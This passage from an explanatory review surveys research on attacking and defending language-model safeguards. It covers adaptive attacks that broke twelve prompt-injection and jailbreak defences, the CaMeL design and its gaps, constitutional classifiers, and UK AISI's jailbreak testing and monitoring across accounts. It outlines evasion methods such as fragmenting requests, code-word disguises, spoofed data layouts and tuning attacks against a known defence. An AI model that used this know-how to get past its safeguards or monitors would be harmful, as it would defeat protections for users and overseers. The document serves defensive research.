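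OpenAI has more computing power and expertise than most attackers, but its testing had to end, and attackers can keep using better methods as they appear. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the result. It did not release the fine-tuned models, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check them directly.

The comparison with other open-weight models is the weaker of the two arguments for release. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last one, capabilities can rise a long way without any single release appearing to matter. Comparison with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, but a developer whose model crosses the threshold will need either a safeguard that survives fine-tuning or to keep the weights private.

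## Twelve defences retested, and one defence by system design

Sabre and TAR looked strong at first because their developers had tested them with attacks that were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose and tuned an attack for each defence and broke all 12. For ten of them, the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time on one or more models, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

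The 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organisations. Five of them had also helped design CaMeL, a defence that controls what an agent may do with the text it reads. The study left out CaMeL because the attacks could not have worked on most of the chosen tasks.

### Why fixed tests mislead

Many developers test a defence on a fixed collection of attack texts that worked on earlier models. A defence can pass by recognising those texts. A mail filter could likewise block every message in a public archive of frauds, but a fraudster could reword one and try again. Training a defence on known attacks carries the same risk, since new attacks will differ from the training examples.

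Other developers use an automated attack from an earlier paper, often with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Even an adaptive attack may be too weak if the defence's own developers run it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke 13 defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the underlying model already resists the attack. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, puts an agent in a simulated environment with tools such as email and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. Its standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even when Nasr and colleagues added no defence, so the test can't show whether a defence works on that model. The team's own attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

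### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks in the study repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next round of proposals. The team used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they produce the proposals.

Gradient attacks need white-box access and work much as they do on image classifiers, but a token can't change slightly the way a pixel can. The calculated improvement usually falls between real tokens, and moving to the nearest one loses much of the benefit. The team considers these attacks unreliable and used them on only one defence.

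In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model wrote the candidate attacks. It received the system's response and a score, and had five attempts per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each test case and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour whatever had scored well. The attacking model had no safety training, and the team gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

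The search attacks work like selective breeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates eight at a time, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. If the first 50 attempts all fail, the scores still show which came closest. The program also keeps the best candidates of different lengths and kinds, so one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas.

The fourth family is people, who do the same four steps by hand.

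### Results by type of defence

The simplest defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while their own search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

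The contrast is less dramatic when the model stays the same. The 1% comes from a version of Llama whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack often worked in spite of the defences:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
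| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate models that look for injected instructions. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also flagged so much harmless text that Gemini completed about half as many tasks as before. PromptGuard had little effect on either attacks or ordinary work. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

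A third group of defences trains the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, the hardened version of Llama, succeeded 2% of the time in the fixed test and 96% of the time when the search attack was used. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, usually because the attack text posed as instructions from the system's operator. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien's team had combined with filtered training data, failed against 100% of the jailbreaks. RPO, a third prompting defence, is also meant to stop jailbreaks, but the reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time.

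The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injected instructions. The team got past this check every time and made the model do a task other than the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the injected text presumably caused it. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the team told the attacking model how MELON works, the model found texts that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. This comparison is the study's clearest measurement of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker.

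### The contest

More than 500 people entered a contest to attack agents in AgentDojo. The contest had 40 challenges, ten models, five of the defences and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter while working, then watched its reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not say whether a defence was active. Shorter attacks earned more points, which discouraged people from submitting one long text repeatedly.

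Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search attack also tried. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts on each. This compares many people with a single run of the search attack. Of the three people who tried all 29 combinations, one did better than the search attack, with 75%, and two did worse.

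Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge, but one of their tables lists a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5, with and without a detector. Successes may have been counted more strictly in the table, since the contest also required the agent to finish the user's task, or they may have been so rare that the rate rounded to 0.0%.

MELON looks better when judged by the share of attempts that succeeded, which it cut from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. A defence that makes most attempts fail is worth having, even if it can't stop someone who keeps trying. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting, but differences in who attempted each version and how much they had practised could explain the increase.

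The team told the companies whose models it used about the purpose and scope of the contest. The team's ethics statement does not mention any contact with the developers of the 12 defences. The team published its methods and examples of successful attack texts in a preprint, arguing that developers would otherwise keep deploying defences that only appear to work.

### How far the results reach

The study sets no limit on the attacker's computing power, because it tests whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing power that takes. Cryptographers make a similar assumption, but breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. Renting processors for a few days is a significant expense for a petty criminal but not for a government. In practice, when the search attack beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. Spotlighting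 raised the median from 13 to 14.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker received feedback that real attackers usually lack. The search attack used the agent's responses and, for detectors, a confidence score. Someone who plants text on a web page usually sees neither, though they may be able to practise on their own copy of the assistant. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who knows neither the defence nor the user's request and learns only how often each text succeeds. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, this attacker still raised the success rate from 0% to 28%. Defences can therefore fail against a weaker attacker too, but the success rates of 90% and above were achieved by an unusually well-informed one.

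Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone, whereas companies combine them. They did test two layers together by adding the external defences to the hardened version of Llama. With PIGuard, the search attack succeeded 64% of the time on the hardened model and 61% on the ordinary one, so the extra training didn't help. They also say their attacks got past several guardrails at once, but the paper gives no separate results for this.

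The team kept the original papers' tests where it could, so the scores for the 12 defences measure different things and are not a ranking. Some measure harmful answers, some measure forbidden actions, and the score for Data Sentinel is the accuracy on a substitute task.

GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the headline results. The search attack succeeded against it at most 81% of the time, and only 47% of the time with Spotlighting. The team believes more attempts would have raised these rates, but did not test this. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) supports that view with newer models. The most robust model in its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% with the full budget. Resistance also fell when a more capable model did the attacking.

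### Protection outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defensive set-ups for a model that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A program can easily look for a known password in an answer, but checking an agent that sends emails and moves money requires more elaborate rules.

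CaMeL provides such rules. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains the underlying problem in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A language model reads the user's request and the untrusted text as a single stream of tokens, and no known method reliably makes it follow instructions in the request and ignore those in the untrusted text.

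In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. This keeps an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but the attacker can still corrupt the information the quarantined model passes on. CaMeL adds a program that tracks where every piece of information came from.

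### One email task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model writes a short program with three commands: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send a reminder with a fixed subject and text to that address. The model writes all this without seeing the email.
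2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first command. It labels the email as untrusted because an outsider may have written it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the label of the email it came from.
4. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

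Suppose an attacker wrote the email and hid an instruction in it to forward the user's whole mailbox. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program contains no command to forward mail. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In the two-model design, the reminder would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter detects that the address is unknown and comes from an untrusted email, so it requires the user's approval before sending the reminder.

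The labels can also record who may read a piece of information, which lets a company stop confidential documents from leaving. The Batch Isolation Checker follows users' data through a model's computation graph in a similar way. CaMeL's quarantined model can also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that provides the privileged model never sees the emails.

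### Benchmark results and cost

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise states that CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The team had switched off the security policies, so this result comes only from separating planning from reading.

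The case for CaMeL rests on its design as well as its low score on AgentDojo, which would normally be weak evidence. If the privileged model never reads the injected text, no rewording of that text can change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL for this reason. They suggested testing such defences on tasks where the attacker has some influence over the steps.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a plan for such tests. The attackers would know the policies, try to forge the labels and try to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether defences of this kind would withstand a strong adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues found five defences that almost completely stopped the fixed attack on GPT-4o mini. In an encouraging early result, their adaptive attack made progress against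 all of them except Progent, which also controls an agent's actions.

The size of the loss in usefulness is less clear. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at writing programs. Nasr and colleagues say that defences which plan first suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) makes the same criticism. The two sides may have different tasks in mind. CaMeL can easily plan how to send Bob a reminder, but it can't plan how to carry out a request in the latest email until someone reads that email.

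Requests of the second kind are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, and they point out that people often leave details to an agent. Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept the loss and recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025) summarises their paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

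Someone must also write and maintain CaMeL's policies. If the policies are strict, the assistant asks for approval so often that the user may start to agree without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged both problems and wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, lists their paper as part of the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

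### Two gaps in CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who included CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, found that several agents can be secure individually but not as a group. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

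The first two agents treat the data as untrusted, and their plans don't change. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the entire request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address. To prevent this, the team sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%, but it also reduced the system's usefulness somewhat further.

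The other gap concerns false information. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that contain no instructions. For example, the body of an email can imitate the layout of the mail program's own data, so that the model mistakes part of the body for a second message from someone the user trusts. The agent still does what the user asked, but uses the attacker's data.

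Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading defences for agents, but attacks using false data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Most defences, including the two-model design, aim to separate instructions from data, but false data can mislead an agent without being treated as an instruction. A policy in CaMeL can check where a value came from, but not whether it is true. However, the attacker needs to know the format of the agent's data. Choi and colleagues found related flaws in browser and coding agents, and reported them to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nanobrowser before submitting the paper. The first three acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not yet replied. The team released its benchmarks and attacks.

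### Why attack papers outnumber defence papers

One team broke 12 defences in a single paper, which suggests that attacks are easier to publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance. Youqian Zhang, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, collected 16 surveys of AI security and classified the papers they cite. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defence. The ratio varied greatly between conferences:

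| Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

Zhang attributes the imbalance mostly to the standard of proof. An attack paper has to show one failure of one system, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models against attackers who adapt, without making those models less useful. Every new model also gives attackers a new target. Academics can demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory, but fixing it may require changes to a company's product, and companies often keep their defences secret.

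The count depends heavily on which surveys are included. One survey, on attacks with black-box access, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and another, on provable robustness, cites 19 and 162. Before duplicates were removed, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers was 1.40. It would be 1.10 without the first survey and 1.92 without the second. The ratios for individual conferences depend on the same selection and cover only the papers that the surveys cite. They also can't show whether reviewers favour attacks, because nobody counted the submissions. Of a further 21 surveys, Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15, and the average was 2.15.

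It may also be appropriate for researchers to publish more on attacks than defences, since they need to know how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for adversarial examples or model theft, which researchers have studied for years. The gap between attack and defence papers also widened between 2017 and 2022, although one might have expected it to close as the field matured. Zhang takes more seriously the objection that useful defences exist but are too expensive or awkward to deploy, in which case more papers would achieve little.

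The twelve-defence study suggests another objection. If most published defences fail once someone attacks them properly, more papers like them would improve the ratio without protecting anyone. A few defences that survive independent attack would be worth more, but they would need reviewers who value narrow claims that stand up to testing.

### Harder to define and harder to measure

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, argues that researchers now face harder problems than they did with image classifiers. Attacks on image classifiers had a numerical limit and succeeded if they caused a wrong label, yet researchers made slow progress even on that problem.

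A jailbreak has no comparable limit, because the attacker may write anything. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but it may mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack or be misled by the same attack as the model under test. A defence that filters answers with the same judge would get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge marks as harmful.

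Automated attackers also exploit poor scoring. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating the target phrase many times, which did not test the defence. The team therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand.

Success is easier to define for prompt injection, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email. But the test needs a realistic environment, which takes a lot of work to build and may have faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found an AgentDojo task in which the agent has to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's details, so the agent cannot complete the task under any defence. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which is sensible but incompatible with a benchmark that expects immediate action.

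Other researchers often can't repeat the tests either. Companies update their models without announcing it, so an attack that fails a month later may have been run against a different version. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports difficulty comparing its attack with earlier ones because few teams had released code that reproduces their results.

Rando and colleagues argue that a model's resistance to typical attacks is little evidence of how it would hold up in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. They are responding to the possibility that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models may be harder to attack. Companies increasingly rely on several layers of filters around a model. Rando and colleagues accept that these filters protect users, but warn that they also make rigorous outside testing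 harder.

They recommend that authors say whether a paper is meant to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm may be enough for exposing a danger, but advancing understanding requires a precise problem on which researchers can measure progress. CaMeL comes close to providing one, because its central claim is that untrusted text can't add a step to the agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues could therefore disprove the claim for groups of agents with a single counterexample, without needing agreement on what counts as harmful.

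## Safety classifiers and their testing by the UK government

CaMeL limits what an AI agent can do, but it does little to stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. UK AISI attacks these safeguards, in some cases before a model's release, and tells the companies what it finds.

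### Universal jailbreaks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and draw out detailed, specific answers. An attacker with a universal jailbreak is in effect using a model without safeguards, whereas many jailbreaks produce one harmful answer and then fail on the next question.

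The definition follows from the threat model. A person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right, so a trick that works only occasionally is of limited use. If the process has ten independent steps, and the attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed enough answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a fuller version of this calculation, which also counts partial answers, and call it illustrative. It probably overstates how well the defence works, because a real attacker can retry the failed steps or look some of them up.

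### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team begins with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. In chemistry, permitted topics include school chemistry and lists of common medicines, while forbidden topics include how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate new attacks. The team also adds harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers learn what to let through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples within the same system.

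The team fine-tunes two language models on this material. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the end. After t tokens, it estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops writing as soon as

max(p₁, …, pₜ) > c

where c is a threshold that Anthropic chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks and more innocent answers.

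To measure what each part contributes, the team reran a sample of the human testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### Human testing, false refusals and cost

Anthropic recruited the testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours in total.

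None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but a software fault had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. They reworded questions until little of the harmful meaning remained, or elicited very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

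This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it unusable as a product. For a second version, the team used smaller classifiers and more examples of permitted content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did (0.38 percentage points), a difference that was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of computing answers. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the bounty's testers had attacked the prototype, so at this stage neither version had been shown both to withstand human attackers and to refuse few ordinary requests.

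Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days, no one got answers to all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The participants had an automated grader that showed them when an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic has since opened a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks.

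### What changed in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first system. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer with code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent unless the classifier also sees the request that made the phrase a code for something else. These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without them, but 49% with one such method and 32.3% with another.

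The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool than the earlier pair but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. False alarms from this first classifier use some computing time but don't cause refusals.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's own internal state. If h is that state, the probe calculates

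p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned in training and σ turns any score into a probability. The main model has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe raises an alarm, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

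Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, which complicates training the probe. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would lead the probe to give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful. The team instead averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens and weights the penalty at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is that average. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty. A single confident false alarm still incurs a large penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm can cut off an answer.

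The team compared four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
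| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in extra computing is large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. It also claims 87% fewer refusals of harmless requests, but that figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the first-generation system in the table.

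The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 queries. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage system during its bounty either, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this despite its commercial interest in a good result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR in 2026.

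### How UK AISI tests safeguards

A bounty attracts people with many skills, but they work in their spare time and may stop once they have earned the reward. UK AISI employs people to do this work year-round, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Cunningham's team thanks UK AISI, FAR.AI and the American government's CAISI for attacking versions of its classifiers.

OpenAI describes the access it gave UK AISI in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the document released with the model. One of OpenAI's safeguards is a second language model that reasons about whether a conversation breaks the rules. UK AISI's testers could read that reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI calls this grey-box access because it is between white-box and black-box access. Ordinary attackers lack these aids, so they would normally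 need longer to find the same weakness.

In each round of testing, UK AISI attacked the system and reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system before the next round. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

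Checking a fix against the attack that prompted it is therefore not enough. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found got the model to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and 0% after further changes. The changes stopped that jailbreak, but the repeated rounds with UK AISI showed that others remained. OpenAI released the model anyway. It argues that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that its safeguards only have to make this slow, costly and easy to detect.

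Sometimes nobody outside the company checks the final fix. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify the final set-up.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI, the company being tested. Its public account reasonably leaves out details that could help attackers, and it includes results unfavourable to OpenAI. But nothing in these accounts suggests that UK AISI could have delayed either release.

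### Measuring effort in hours

A success rate can't show whether safeguards are improving if experts eventually break every system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies instead compared how long his team at UK AISI needed to break different models. One took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. UK AISI describes the difference as 40-fold in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and says it has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

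Safeguards have improved, but unevenly across types of request and models. Davies estimated that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for the biological requests that the company had worked hardest to block, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models had improved much less.

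Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training, and only slightly to models becoming more capable. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but the differences were far smaller than 40-fold.

Davies calls hours a rough metric. The figure depends on who is attacking, what tools they have and what they learned from earlier models. A new tool could halve the time without any change to the model, and if the team has become more skilled, the hours will understate how much a defence has improved. The six hours for GPT-5.5 also don't belong in the trend, because they concern cyber attacks and a different set of safeguards. The measure is most useful when one team compares two systems on similar requests at about the same time.

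### A partly published attack

In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The researchers told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Both companies reproduced the attack with UK AISI's help and began work on mitigations. The researchers left significant details of the algorithm out of the paper and released neither code nor attack strings. The paper appeared at ICML 2026.

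UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a blog post by six members of the team, says that both companies had developed specific mitigations by publication and were still testing them with the institute. It adds that the attack took months to develop, whereas Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time, and that the test accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeatedly triggering the classifiers, so UK AISI defeated the classifiers but not all the protections around them.

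The exemption was sensible because a ban would have ended the experiment without showing whether the classifiers worked. The result is still relevant to real attackers, since Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns suggests that a determined group can replace the accounts it loses.

### Monitoring across many interactions

UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. According to the abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the attack is hard to stop in any single interaction, but developing it sets off a relatively large number of alarms. Davies and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning services.

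If a classifier flags 0.05% of an ordinary customer's requests, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month will have one flagged every two months on average, so 20 flags in a month would be very unlikely by chance. But a toxicologist whose work resembles the forbidden subjects might have 2% of requests flagged, which also makes 20 a month. An attacker could spread the work over 20 accounts, each with a single flag. The company has to connect those accounts to catch the attacker, perhaps through payment details, network addresses or similar wording, and to avoid mistaking the toxicologist for one, it has to find out who the customer is and what the requests are for.

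Both remedies reduce users' privacy because the company has to keep records for longer, link them to people and let staff read some of the conversations. OpenAI already does some of this. It may send accounts that pass a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a person, who can restrict or ban them. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that the whole business doesn't lose access when one user misuses a model. For some customers with a lot of security work, OpenAI either keeps the content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk or arranges to exchange information about threats.

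OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" and that it may flag people who are defending computer systems. In response, it offers a programme that gives security researchers wider access if they verify their identity. Those who join face fewer false alarms but give up more privacy, and the programme doesn't help students or hobbyists who can't qualify.

It is hard to judge whether the benefits justify these drawbacks. OpenAI reports that its conversation monitoring catches 94.8% of difficult biological test cases and 80.6% of difficult cyber ones. Its section on account-level enforcement gives neither a comparable figure nor a rate of wrongful bans. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only flagged exchanges, deleting them after a fixed period and letting customers appeal, but it would then miss attackers who work slowly or are rarely flagged.

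### Whether partial publication helps defenders

Carlini's team could publish its full method for stealing a model's final layer because Google and OpenAI had already changed their APIs. UK AISI had no comparable fix to wait for, because its attack is a general method and the institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop it. If it had published nothing until a full fix existed, it might have stayed silent for years, and other developers would have kept trusting classifiers that judge one exchange at a time.

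Those developers can act on the main lesson without the missing details. They can start counting alarms by account and stop relying on any one layer. An attacker needs the details much more. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, and someone working from the paper alone would presumably need longer.

However, skilled attackers can learn from the paper that a solution exists and roughly where to look, which may save them months of doubt. As AI agents improve, they may also need much less time to rebuild code that takes an expert weeks. In October 2026, UK AISI published a related test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding code will delay attackers less than it used to.

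Withholding the code also makes the claims harder to check. An independent academic can't repeat the experiment as Carlini did with Sabre, and a small developer can't easily test its own classifier against the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI did confirm the results, and neither had any reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. It is harder to verify that the mitigations work, because only the companies that built them and the institute that helped can test them properly.

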